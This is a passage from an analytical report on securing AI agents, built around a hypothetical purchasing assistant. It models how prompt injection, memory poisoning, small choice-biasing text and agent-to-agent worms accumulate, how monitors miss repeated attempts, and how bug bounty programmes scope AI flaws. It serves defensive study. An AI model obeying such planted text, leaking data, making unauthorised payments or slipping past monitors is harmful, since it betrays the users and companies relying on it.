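An attack then stays open for *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. With *N* attacks, the probability that any is still open after *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − ε)ᵗ.

Suppose 100 different attacks work on the purchasing assistant and testers have a 5% chance of finding each one in a given week. This formula guarantees a 95% chance that none is left only after 149 weeks, almost three years. The guarantee covers only the future, so if the company learns of an attack by losing its price list, the repair doesn't undo that loss.

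Blocking every attack takes much less time when each repair covers a whole family of attacks. Suppose testers instead try one of the 100 attacks at random each week. If each repair blocks only the attack they tried, blocking all 100 takes 519 weeks on average. If the attacks form 10 families of 10 and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 29 weeks. A ban on emailing outsiders blocks a whole family, because it stops every wording that would have made the assistant email the list.

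The third condition is easy to break, since retraining a model or changing a filter can bring back an old flaw. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks that every update must still block, along with harmless inputs that it must let through. The harmless inputs prevent a developer from passing the test by blocking everything.

Longer conversations and new tools make new attacks possible, so the active set can also grow. Majumdar and Chavan prove that, under similar conditions, the defences eventually cover each attack but may never cover all of them at once. Suppose 10 new attacks become possible every week and testers again have a 5% chance each week of finding each open one. An attack then stays open for 20 weeks on average, so about 200 are open at any time, even though developers eventually fix every one.

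Complete coverage may therefore be out of reach, but the defender might still make attacks unprofitable. The second half of the paper treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before choosing a response. The defender chooses *m*, the rate at which it finds and removes a flaw before anyone exploits it, and *μ*, the rate at which it repairs the damage after a break-in. The attacker then decides how much effort to spend on searching. The best choice for the attacker is not to search at all when

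*m* × *μ* ≥ *vr*/*c*

where *v* is what the attacker gains per week of access, *r* is how fast one unit of effort finds a flaw, and *c* is what that unit costs.

Suppose access to the purchasing assistant is worth £4,000 a week to an attacker, and a unit of effort costs £1,000 and finds flaws at a rate of one a week. The threshold is 4,000 × 1 / 1,000 = 4. If the company's two rates are both one a week, their product is only 1. The attacker does best by buying one unit of effort. With it, the attacker finds the flaw first half the time and then has access for a week on average. The expected value of that access is £2,000, and the effort costs £1,000.

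If the company doubles both rates, the product reaches 4. One unit of effort now succeeds only a third of the time and gives access for half a week on average, so it yields about £667 and isn't worth buying. Doubling just one of the rates would leave the attacker with a 29% chance of success.

Deterrence may also cost the company more than it saves. If each week of unauthorised access costs the company £8,000, full deterrence is its best choice only if raising *m* by one costs no more than £1,000 or raising *μ* by one costs no more than £250. Otherwise the company does better to accept some break-ins.

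Majumdar and Chavan chose the values in this example to illustrate the calculation and did not take them from data on real attacks. They also assume that the attacker cares only about profit, so the threshold doesn't apply to someone who attacks for publicity or on behalf of a government. The calculation covers only the outcomes that the company has decided to defend against.

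## Does leftover influence add up in AI agents?

A fix that blocks one harm can leave an agent open to the same attacker on every later task. The purchasing assistant reads B's page before each order, may keep notes between orders, and may send messages that other agents read. The attacker's leftover influence could therefore add up through repeated chances to cause harm, small shifts across many decisions, persistence in memory, and spread to other agents.

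### Repeated chances

Suppose that each time the assistant reads the attacker's text, it does something harmful with probability *p*. If the occasions are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in *n* occasions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attack has a 1% chance of causing harm on each independent attempt, the chance of harm at least once in 100 attempts is 63%. A developer who tried the attack only ten times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no harm, and might wrongly conclude that the fix works.

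The formula can also exaggerate the danger if *n* counts every step, rather than only those that expose the agent to an attack. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which models repeated jailbreak attempts, allows for a stream of prompts in which only some are harmful. If only 2 of the assistant's 100 steps involve a hostile page, the chance of harm is about 2% rather than 63%.

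Using an average for *p* can also mislead. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that when success rates differ between cases, the overall success rate can improve much more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula suggests. If an attack works 2% of the time against half of all purchasing assistants and never against the rest, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on each assistant will succeed against only 43% of them.

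Attack success rates also vary within a task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) varied the turn at which the attacker's text appeared in 20 scenarios. Over the first three turns, each turn of delay cut the odds of success by about two-thirds. This may be partly because some tasks ended before the agent reached the text.

An experiment with agent memory shows how far real results depart from the formula. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They added an attacker's text once, to a tool's output in the first task. The text contained a specific request, such as to transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel. Each later task began with a fresh prompt, so the text could affect later tasks only through memory, meaning notes that the software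 saves after one session and retrieves in later ones.

The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, after another model had refined the attacker's text for each system. The last column applies the formula to each run's length, using the share of later tasks affected as *p*.

| Memory system | Attack worked in the first task | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one later task affected | Runs expected if tasks were independent |
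|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 44% | 71% | 94% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 9% | 30% | 48% |
| Letta | 26% | 46% | 51% | 95% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 21% | 40% | 75% |
| Memora | 25% | 30% | 67% | 86% |

The attack affected fewer runs than the formula predicts because its successes clustered in certain runs. With Letta, it failed in every later task in about half the runs and worked in most later tasks in the others. Clustering lowers the risk of a harm that requires only one success, such as leaking the price list. It doesn't lower the expected number of unauthorised payments, because each affected run contains more of them.

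The chances of a successful attack still added up. With A-MEM, the attack worked in 19% of runs during the first task and in 71% at some later point. A developer who tested only the first task would have missed most of the affected runs.

### Small shifts

An attacker can also cause a loss without ever making the assistant do anything forbidden. If the text on B's page raises the probability of choosing B by *δ*, the expected number of diverted orders is

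*n* × *δ*

With the 15-point tilt, B gains about 30 of every 200 orders, whether or not the orders are independent. Ordinary mistakes partly cancel out over many orders, but mistakes caused by the tilt don't, because they all favour B.

Suppose each order would cost £1,000 from A, and B charges 4% more for the same parts. The 30 diverted orders cost the company an extra £1,200, yet each would comply with a rule against paying over 5% more than the cheapest offer.

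The company might notice the change in B's total. Without the hidden text, B would win about 80 of 200 orders, and chance would usually move that total by no more than 14, so 110 would stand out. But if the text was already on B's page when the company installed the assistant, the company has no record of the assistant's choices without it, and 110 would look normal.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* describes an experiment that measures such shifts in monetary terms. A model chose between two similar products with the same price and ratings, but one product's description had an extra sentence. The researchers then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models.

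With GPT-4o, calling headphones a best-seller with over 10,000 customers offset a price increase of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair. A recommendation from audio experts offset 19.8%. A low-stock warning offset only 1.6%, although GPT-4o picked the product with the warning 95% of the time when prices were equal. So how often an agent chooses a product is a poor predictor of how much a buyer might overpay.

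The effects of different sentences also seemed to add up. When the researchers combined a popularity claim, an expert recommendation and a scarcity warning, they found no sign that one strengthened or weakened another, but they tested only six pairs of products, too few to rule out a moderate interaction. The results varied widely between models. The expert recommendation offset 19.8% with GPT-4o but only 1.6% with Claude Sonnet.

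Not all of this counts as illegitimate influence. The experiment treated the sentences as true, and a sensible buyer might pay extra for a product that experts recommend. The clearest case of influence from wording alone compares "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which state the same fact. The first version offset a 22.3% price difference with GPT-4o but none with Llama 3.3 70B.

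Agents that choose between tools have the same problem. *ToolTweak* (2025) reports that changing tools' names and descriptions raised their selection rate from about 20% to as much as 81%. Paraphrasing the descriptions and filtering out unusual text both reduced the bias. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) examines ordinary sales copy instead of text designed as an attack, and warns that a tool registry can become uninformative if agents can't verify the descriptions in it. An agent that always picks one of several equally good tools breaks no rule, but that tool's owner collects the fees and sees any data the agent sends.

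A shift in an agent's choices may not last. Allouah and colleagues found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a large share of sales between products and switched the model's preference from the bottom row of the page to the top. An update could wipe out an attacker's gains or create new ones. None of these experiments followed a real company's orders over months, so any estimate of a yearly loss is an extrapolation from separate choices.

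### Persistence in memory

Suppose the assistant keeps notes about suppliers. Let *x*ₜ be the bias towards B after session *t*, measured as an increase in the probability of choosing B. If a share *a* of the bias survives into the next session, and each session adds new bias *d*, then

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *a* · *x*ₜ + *d*

When *a* is below 1, the bias levels off at *d*/(1 − *a*). With *a* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.02, it approaches 0.2, or 20 percentage points, and gets halfway there in about seven sessions. When *a* = 1, nothing fades, so the bias grows by *d* each session until the probability of choosing B reaches 100%. If the assistant starts with a 40% chance of choosing B and *d* = 0.02, that takes 30 sessions.

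The value of *a* also matters if the attacker can act only once. Suppose a single page creates a 15-point bias and the assistant places one order per session. If *a* = 0.9, the bias fades and diverts about 1.5 orders in total. If *a* = 1, it diverts 15 of every 100 orders for as long as the company keeps the assistant's memory.

Both patterns appear in a longer experiment by Yang and colleagues, with up to 60 varied tasks per run. In four of the five memory systems, the attack affected fewer tasks over time. With Letta, it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later. Letta includes a core set of notes in every prompt, so once the attacker's text reached those notes, the agent kept receiving it.

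The attack was weaker when the memory already held other material. After the researchers loaded about 50 harmless conversations, the attack affected no later tasks with Letta and 5% of them with Memora, though it still affected 45% of Memora runs at least once. An assistant that a company has used for a year may therefore be safer from this attack than a new one.

Memory can also add new bias without any further action by the attacker. An agent that follows a stored instruction may record what it did, which creates another copy of the instruction. In the experiment with refined texts, between 37% and 63% of the retrievals that returned the attacker's text included a copy made after the first task, depending on the memory system. Deleting only the original note would have left those copies in place.

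To plant a note, the attacker has to get the assistant to save it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested documents designed to make assistants store false memories about their users. When the assistants controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about matters such as a user's preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of these, but only 6.5% of the false memories meant to change an agent's actions.

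When a separate program managed the memory, the whole attack, from the document to the later behaviour, succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model. For agents' actions, the range was 3% to 66%. Success never exceeded 5% on unrelated topics. This limits the damage to a general assistant, but a purchasing assistant chooses suppliers in almost every session, so a false note about B would nearly always be relevant.

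*MemPoison* (2026) reports that poisoned memories moved the answers of ten undefended agents towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. The same agents scored at least 91% on ordinary tasks when their memory was clean. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) attributes an earlier attack's success rates, above 70% on most datasets, largely to idealised conditions. Pulipaka and colleagues retried some of their successful attacks on live products, and ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. Because they chose attacks that had already worked, these figures don't show how often a new attack would succeed.

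Companies are already trying this on real users. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant promotional memories in AI assistants. Many of the prompts were attached to "Summarize with AI" buttons and instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were ordinary businesses in fields such as finance, health and law. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but does not report how many assistants followed them or how many recommendations changed.

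### Spread between agents

The purchasing assistant might send its supplier comparison to a budgeting agent, which then writes to other agents. If each steered agent meets *k* others and steers each with probability *p*, it steers *k* × *p* agents on average. After *h* rounds, the expected number of newly steered agents is

(*k* × *p*)ʰ

With *k* = 3 and *p* = 50%, this is about 58 agents after ten rounds. With *p* = 20%, the chain usually dies out after reaching an average of 1.5 agents beyond the first. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that the dividing line between growth and dying out is *k* = 1/*p*.

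Researchers tested messages designed to make an agent adopt an idea or perform an action and then pass the message on. In one set of experiments, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so a message could survive only in an agent's files. Agents that had saved the message in a file loaded into every prompt passed it on 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere. At these rates, the message would reach a growing number of agents if each agent met at least two others when the file was loaded into every prompt, or at least six when the message was saved elsewhere.

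A message can keep spreading after it has stopped advancing the attacker's goal. One message that first promoted American dominance turned into a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on. Messages that agents copied word for word were more stable, but harmful ones still spread less well than harmless ones.

In these experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on any of the messages that asked for an action, and a short warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely, even against messages adapted to the warning. In a simulated social network, messages that relied on text alone failed to spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found several attempts to spread messages on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, but none was very successful.

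Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had more success in *AgentWorm* with an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for long-running agents. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models and passed through as many as five agents in a row. It weakened mainly when the models had to reproduce the attack text themselves and altered it. OpenClaw's existing option to isolate an agent from the rest of the computer stopped the attack completely, but almost none of the public configurations the researchers surveyed used effective controls of this kind.

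### Resets, checks and caps

A company can limit how long a bias lasts by clearing the assistant's memory. If the bias grows by 2 points per session and never fades, a reset every ten sessions keeps it to 20 points. The reset has to cover every place where the text might survive, including files and later copies. It also deletes useful notes, and the assistant may pick up the same bias the next time it reads B's page. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a more general conflict in which saving and retrieving more material helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more ways in.

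Checks during a conversation can also correct drift. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far smaller models' predictions moved away from GPT-4.1's over conversations of about eight to ten turns. They fitted a recurrence like the one for memory and found that the difference levelled off. In simulated customer conversations, reminding the models of the user's goal reduced the average difference by 6% to 12%.

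This is weak evidence about attackers, because the conversations had no attacker and no memory between sessions. The fit also doesn't show that anything pulled the models back. In two of the three models fitted, almost none of the drift carried over from one turn to the next, but random variation around a fixed level would produce the same result.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested defences against an actual attack by adding instructions that told assistants not to save memories on the orders of an outside document. The best version cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 from 99.4% to zero, or to 2.6% when the attacker adapted to it. With the same defence on Kimi K2.6, 6.2% of the original attacks succeeded, as did 64.6% of the adapted ones.

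Permissions can cap the total damage even when influence keeps growing. The company could limit each supplier to half of every 200 orders. B would then receive 100 orders instead of 110, and the number diverted would fall from 30 to 20. Software can enforce this rule exactly, but it would also block some legitimate orders when B was the better choice.

### Monitors also get repeated chances to fail

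The chance that a harm monitor misses something also grows with repeated attempts. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of missing each harmful action, an agent that attempts 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the monitor stops the agent and alerts someone the first time it detects an attempt, that chance falls to 1%, because the attacker succeeds only if the monitor misses the first attempt. This assumes that the attacker can't start again elsewhere.

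If a task is stopped at the first alarm, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps would interrupt 63% of harmless 100-step tasks. The monitor's misses may also cluster, since a wording that gets past it once will often do so again.

Repeated chances therefore don't give either criterion an automatic advantage. Suppose hidden text makes the assistant attempt a leak at 10% of steps and the monitor misses 1% of attempts. If the monitor never stops the task, the chance of a leak over 100 steps is about 10%. Making either the model ten times harder to steer or the monitor ten times less likely to miss an attempt would cut this to about 1%. The email tool that delivers only inside the company reduces the risk more than either change, however many steps the task takes.

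### When the harm criterion needs a wider view

Repeated chances of a leak are a reason to measure harm over a longer period while keeping the harm criterion. Suppose the company accepts a leak probability of 1 in 10,000 and each order carries a risk of 1 in 20,000. Every order meets the threshold, but over 10,000 orders the chance of at least one leak is 39%. The company can correct this by applying its threshold to a whole year of orders.

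When influence spreads between agents, assessing it likewise requires looking beyond a single agent. The spread also makes responsibility harder to assign. If the purchasing assistant passes an attacker's instruction to another company's payment agent, the theft appears in that company's logs, and the assistant's developer may see nothing wrong. The developer could forbid the assistant from passing on instructions that came from untrusted text, but recognising them would usually require a fallible judge.

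To account for persistence, tests mostly need to run for several sessions. The harm criterion can identify some attacks before they affect a decision. For example, a false note saying that the company prefers B is an improper change to stored information, which fits NIST's definition of an integrity violation. The log shows when the assistant saved it. This early detection fails when the assistant records a true statement such as "we ordered from B last month". If hidden text caused that order, the note can bias later decisions without containing anything false.

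The harm criterion has most difficulty with small shifts. Its defenders can count the £1,200 loss as a harm, but, as with the tilted shopping assistant, nobody can establish that loss from the log of 200 orders without measuring influence. A cap on B's share can limit the loss without anyone measuring it, but only if the diversion is large enough to reach the cap.

Smaller tilts would be even harder to detect. Allouah and colleagues measured a gain of 2.5 to 6 percentage points from rewritten product descriptions. In 200 orders, that would give B 5 to 12 extra, and B's total could easily vary that much by chance.

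## What bug bounty programmes accept as a vulnerability

A company that can't detect a small bias in its orders may need an outside researcher to find the cause. Whether researchers look for such flaws depends partly on what developers will pay for.

### Why a programme needs a scope

A company uses a bounty programme to buy information about flaws its own staff missed. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), the payments also give hackers a reason to report a flaw instead of exploiting it. The programme's scope lists the products researchers may test and the kinds of finding that earn money. Without a scope, the company couldn't budget for rewards, and researchers would have to guess which work was worth doing.

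Rules about duplicates matter especially for prompt injection. Under its public policy dated May 2026, Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once when several vulnerabilities share an underlying cause. If every wording that steered a model earned $1,000, someone could use a program to generate rewordings and collect thousands of rewards for the same flaw. But if the company treated steering itself as the underlying cause, only the first person to report it would earn a reward, and all later reports would be duplicates.

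### What an injection has to achieve

GitHub doesn't pay for influence over Copilot's output alone, and it applies that rule separately to each product. Its coding agent takes on a task, such as fixing a reported bug, and proposes changes to one repository (a project's store of code). Using text in the bug report to steer the agent within that repository isn't enough to earn a bounty. A finding can qualify if the agent reaches a secret or repository outside its assignment, or if its changes enter a protected part of the project without the required review.

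These limits are security boundaries, which a system is meant to stop anyone from crossing without permission. GitHub sets another for its MCP server, which lets outside AI systems use GitHub with a user's credentials. Getting the server to return data that those credentials shouldn't give access to counts as a vulnerability, but getting a model to call the wrong tool doesn't.

GitHub also rejects reports that untrusted text influenced a suggested change which the user then approved, because the outcome "follows from your decision". A researcher has to show the change taking effect without the usual confirmation. This rule is reasonable when the user can see what is wrong with the change, but less so for the purchasing assistant, since an employee who approves the order from B may be relying on a comparison that the attacker has skewed.

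Google opened a programme for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek reports rewards of up to $20,000 for an attack that modifies a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives as examples an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of the victim's email to the attacker. According to Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google excludes jailbreaks and injections that affect only content, and asks people to report those through the product.

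Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered injections into any tool whose response "is used to make decisions that directly affect victim users". That could include the tilt towards B. The rules accepted repeatable methods of abuse, such as a technique for manipulating a Google Maps rating with large numbers of undetected fake reviews, but not single instances, such as a report that one business probably has fake ratings.

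In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that covers attacks in which text can "reliably hijack" a victim's agent and make it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, including those that only produce rude language. OpenAI may also reward flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

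Anthropic's policy covers "infrastructure and code" and excludes jailbreaks and other issues with a model's content and responses. Anthropic does welcome reports of ways to make its coding agent, Claude Code, run commands without the user's permission. In May 2026 it was preparing a broader fix for those flaws and warned that it would probably close reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. When users let the agent edit files without asking, Anthropic holds them responsible if other software then runs those files.

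### How Microsoft narrowed its definition

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023) came closer to the influence criterion. It counted inserting a command that made the model perform "a completely different task" as a vulnerability, but not inserting irrelevant information into a prompt. Hidden text clearly meets that standard if it makes the purchasing assistant email its price list. An instruction to prefer B is a borderline case, because the assistant is still comparing suppliers.

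Even in 2023, Microsoft considered who an attack affected. It excluded attacks that changed only what the attacker saw, and it rated attacks as more severe if their results reached other users or were used in decisions about them.

The current table defines prompt injection as injecting instructions that cause unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". Microsoft rates an attack as critical if it can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to do something, such as click a link, the rating drops to important. The table also describes an attacker who can "influence or manipulate the generated output", but gives this no severity rating.

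Microsoft assesses content-related issues under a separate list, which also has no severity ratings. The tilt towards B also fits this list poorly. The closest categories cover content meant to deceive the public and unfair treatment of people based on demographic characteristics. But Microsoft reserves the right to classify issues that neither list covers.

Microsoft changed its treatment of system prompts in the same direction. In 2023, it listed extracting a model's system prompt as a type of vulnerability, but in its current table it classifies this as not a vulnerability.

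Microsoft (2025) partly explains why it requires a security impact by noting that only some of the ways an injection can manipulate a model's output have one. Yet Microsoft's security researchers treat biased advice as a serious outcome. When they found companies trying to plant promotional memories in AI assistants, Microsoft warned that "compromised" assistants could give subtly biased recommendations about health, finance and security. The severity table gives no rating to this kind of outcome when it involves no leak or unauthorised action.

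The rewards also favour reports about consequences. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays up to $8,000 for critical "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, but up to $12,000 for critical information disclosure. It pays the higher amount for a report that qualifies under both, and nothing for low-severity findings. A researcher who uses an injection to leak data may therefore earn more for documenting the leak than for documenting the injection alone.

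If the purchasing assistant were covered by each of these three programmes, the rules would probably give the following results.

| Finding | GitHub | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's page tilts the recommendation | No reward | No reward | No reward, unless the tilt counts as a harmful action |
| B's page makes the assistant email the price list in every test | May qualify | May qualify | May qualify |
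| B's page makes it email the list in 1 test out of 10 | May qualify | May qualify if Microsoft can reproduce it | No reward |
| A user gets the assistant to insult that same user | No reward | No reward | No reward |

### What the 50% rule excludes

OpenAI's minimum success rate of 50% is 5,000 times the limit the purchasing company chose for leaks, which was 1 in 10,000. An attack that works 10% of the time falls below this minimum, yet an attacker with ten independent tries would succeed at least once 65% of the time. If the attacker instead sent the same email to many people and 10,000 users' agents read it, about 1,000 thefts would succeed.

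The published rule doesn't define what counts as a single attempt. Suppose a researcher submits seven emails as one attack, and each has an independent 10% chance of working. At least one will work 52% of the time, so the set meets the required success rate, although each email alone would not.

The rule also doesn't specify how many times to run the attack. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of its success rate. An attack that works 50% of the time will succeed fewer than five times in 38% of ten-run tests, and one that works 40% of the time will succeed at least five times in 37% of them. So two honest testers could easily disagree about whether an attack near the threshold qualifies.

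OpenAI still has good reasons to want reliable attacks. Its engineers need to see an attack work before they can study it, and to see it fail after the repair. If an attack used to work half the time, five failures in a row are good evidence of a change, because an unrepaired system would produce them only 3% of the time. If it worked 10% of the time, equally strong evidence takes 33 failures in a row. A company that automates its tests can run an attack that many times without much trouble.

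A fixed threshold also excludes more attacks as models improve. If other models become as resistant to known injections as Claude Fable 5.1, and the remaining successes are spread across many attacks, few of those attacks will succeed often enough to meet a 50% rule. Some security companies report unreliable attacks anyway. Tenable's advisory *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a coding agent that followed instructions in a file's name. It rates the flaw as medium severity, though it says the method did not work on every attempt.

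A rule based on both severity and reliability would work better in these cases. A 50% success rate may be a sensible minimum for an attack that makes an agent send an embarrassing message, but it is much too high for one that empties a bank account.

### Bounties for steering a model

Some programmes pay for steering a model even when no harm has been demonstrated. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of its ChatGPT agent, a single prompt that got it to answer all ten questions in a test about biological and chemical dangers. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. FeedBagel's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty Program with Rewards Up to $30,000* mentions a later biology bounty for GPT-5.5.

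In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes the same kind of test for a later version of its safeguards. Both times, researchers attacked unreleased safeguards so that Anthropic could learn about flaws before they affected anyone.

OpenAI used the test questions as a proxy for harm. Researchers did not have to show that an answer had helped someone make a weapon, and no responsible company would ask for that. OpenAI also paid more for prompts that worked more generally. A prompt that works on all ten questions is evidence that an attacker can steer the model to many different ends, which is the first premise of the argument for removing the cause. However, OpenAI admitted only selected researchers and required them to keep their findings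 confidential, so other developers could learn little from the results.

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, buys flaws in other companies' models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets past a model's guardrails, and $15,000 for extracting a model's learned parameters. 0DIN doesn't have to repair these models, so it can buy a flaw without knowing how anyone would fix it.

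0DIN also offers $5,000 for "content manipulation", which its *Security Boundaries* describes as injecting harmful or misleading material into the data that a model consumes or produces. The page lists skewed results among the consequences, so the tilt towards B might qualify, although 0DIN's example involves poisoned training data. 0DIN counts a model's guardrails as security boundaries, whereas GitHub uses the term for limits on what a system can reach. A rule that requires researchers to cross a security boundary can therefore fit either criterion, depending on what the company calls a boundary.

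### How common these rules are

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from lists by the market research firm Gartner, covering nine AI-related categories, then searched company websites, bounty platforms and the web for rules about reporting vulnerabilities. They found 168 policy documents, but no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the companies (36%).

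Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Two researchers independently sorted a sample of 100 relevant passages by theme and mostly agreed, and the team then sorted the full set. They also counted how often policies explicitly accepted or excluded each type of finding.

| Type of finding | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
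| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

When policies described a flaw by the security goal it violated, such as protecting data or preventing unauthorised actions, they accepted it 91% of the time. This suggests that companies more readily accept reports of a familiar kind of damage than reports about a model's behaviour.

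The 71% for prompt injection does not measure support for the influence criterion, because a company that accepts injections may require them to cause a security impact, as GitHub does. The percentage is also based on only 14 mentions. Companies that never mention AI may still accept such reports under their general rules. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a policy that didn't mention AI, but it patched an injection that let an attacker run code. The study followed policy changes up to August 2025, so it does not cover Google's October programme or OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty.

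Most bounty rules don't fully follow the harm criterion either. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents involving companies in their sample, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. News coverage probably inflates the 41%, as the researchers acknowledge. But people can reasonably claim protection from discrimination, and a programme that excludes reports of it uses a narrower test than harm, because it pays for harms that its security team recognises and can investigate.

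### Four Copilot reports that Microsoft declined

In January 2026 the engineer John Russell publicly disagreed with Microsoft about four reports on Copilot. According to the technology blog TecnetOne, the reports covered direct and indirect prompt injections that revealed Copilot's system prompt, a way around its file-type limits, and commands that ran inside its isolated Linux environment. Microsoft closed the cases, saying the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to the security blog HackingPassion.

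Microsoft's reasons were that the behaviour crossed no security boundary, that its effects stayed within the user's own session, and that it gave nobody unauthorised data or privileges. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude rejected the same inputs, so Microsoft could not blame the behaviour on a limitation that all language models share.

The decision is consistent with Microsoft's severity table, which excludes system prompt extraction. OWASP takes a similar view, treating a revealed system prompt as a risk when it contains sensitive data or when the application relies on it to enforce security rules. Isolated environments are also meant for running commands, though escaping from one would be different.

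Microsoft's point about the user's own session is weaker for the indirect injection, because someone other than the user can write it. Showing the victim a system prompt may do no damage, but an attacker might use the same route to deliver a more harmful instruction. The file restriction is harder to judge without knowing what it protects. Bypassing it harms nobody else if it only stops users from uploading files that Copilot handles badly, but could matter a great deal if it keeps dangerous files away from Microsoft's own systems.

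Russell's comparison with Claude is good evidence that Microsoft could block those inputs. It doesn't show that accepting them harms anyone, so it supports the case much more under the influence criterion than under Microsoft's rules.

### Payment rules and definitions

Companies have sensible reasons not to pay for every report that an attacker can steer a model. GitHub already knows that untrusted text can influence Copilot, so it learns little from another demonstration. Checking reports also takes staff time, and AI tools can produce reports in large numbers. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI.

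Another argument for excluding AI flaws is that the company would have nothing specific to repair. OpenAI, quoted by Piao and colleagues, described model safety issues as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google's abuse rules similarly distinguished a vulnerability, which requires a fix, from a risk inherent to a product feature. Only two companies in the study excluded AI flaws because they couldn't patch them, while eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact and seven said the model was behaving as expected. The lack of a repair is a good reason not to pay repeatedly for the same finding, even if the flaw is real.

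A rejected bug bounty report doesn't prove that a product is free of a flaw, and a paid one doesn't prove that the company considers the issue a vulnerability. The second person to report a leak usually earns nothing, even though the leak is real. Microsoft excludes publicly known vulnerabilities from its Copilot rewards but still calls them vulnerabilities. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, by contrast, accepts some issues "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability".

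At Microsoft, though, what earns a reward is closely connected to what counts as a vulnerability. The Copilot programme bases its rewards on the severity table, and Microsoft told Russell that the findings were not vulnerabilities, not just that it wouldn't pay for them. It is understandable that researchers treat such rules as definitions.

The rules also affect which flaws researchers work on. Someone who discovers a reliable way to steer an assistant may earn nothing for reporting only the method. They could instead keep it secret, use it to demonstrate one leak, and look for another once the developer blocks the first. Each new leak might earn a separate reward. Anthropic's policy of paying once for a shared cause reduces this incentive, but only if Anthropic recognises that the leaks are related.

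A report about a root cause can also go unrewarded when one company's product uses another company's model. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. If an OpenAI model caused a bias in Copilot's recommendations, Microsoft might not reward the report because the bias had no security impact, and OpenAI might not reward it because the agent took no harmful action. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies selling products built on another company's model either forward relevant reports or tell researchers where to send them.

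Unpaid channels fill part of the gap. Anthropic has an email address for reporting jailbreaks and other safety concerns, and GitHub has one for reporting patterns of insecure code in Copilot's suggestions. A researcher can send a finding about steering to these addresses, but has little financial reason to spend weeks producing one.

The universal jailbreak bounties suggest a way to pay for such work without paying for every rewording. The company chooses the tasks and the required result in advance, then rewards only the first method that succeeds. A developer could offer the same kind of prize for hidden text that shifts an assistant's choices across a fixed set of purchases. The developer would have to test each purchase many times with and without the text, but would know the maximum reward before anyone submitted a report.

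## When an AI flaw receives a CVE number

A company's bounty rules cover only its own products. The CVE list is the closest thing to a shared register of vulnerabilities, and security teams around the world use it to decide what to patch.

### What a CVE record is for

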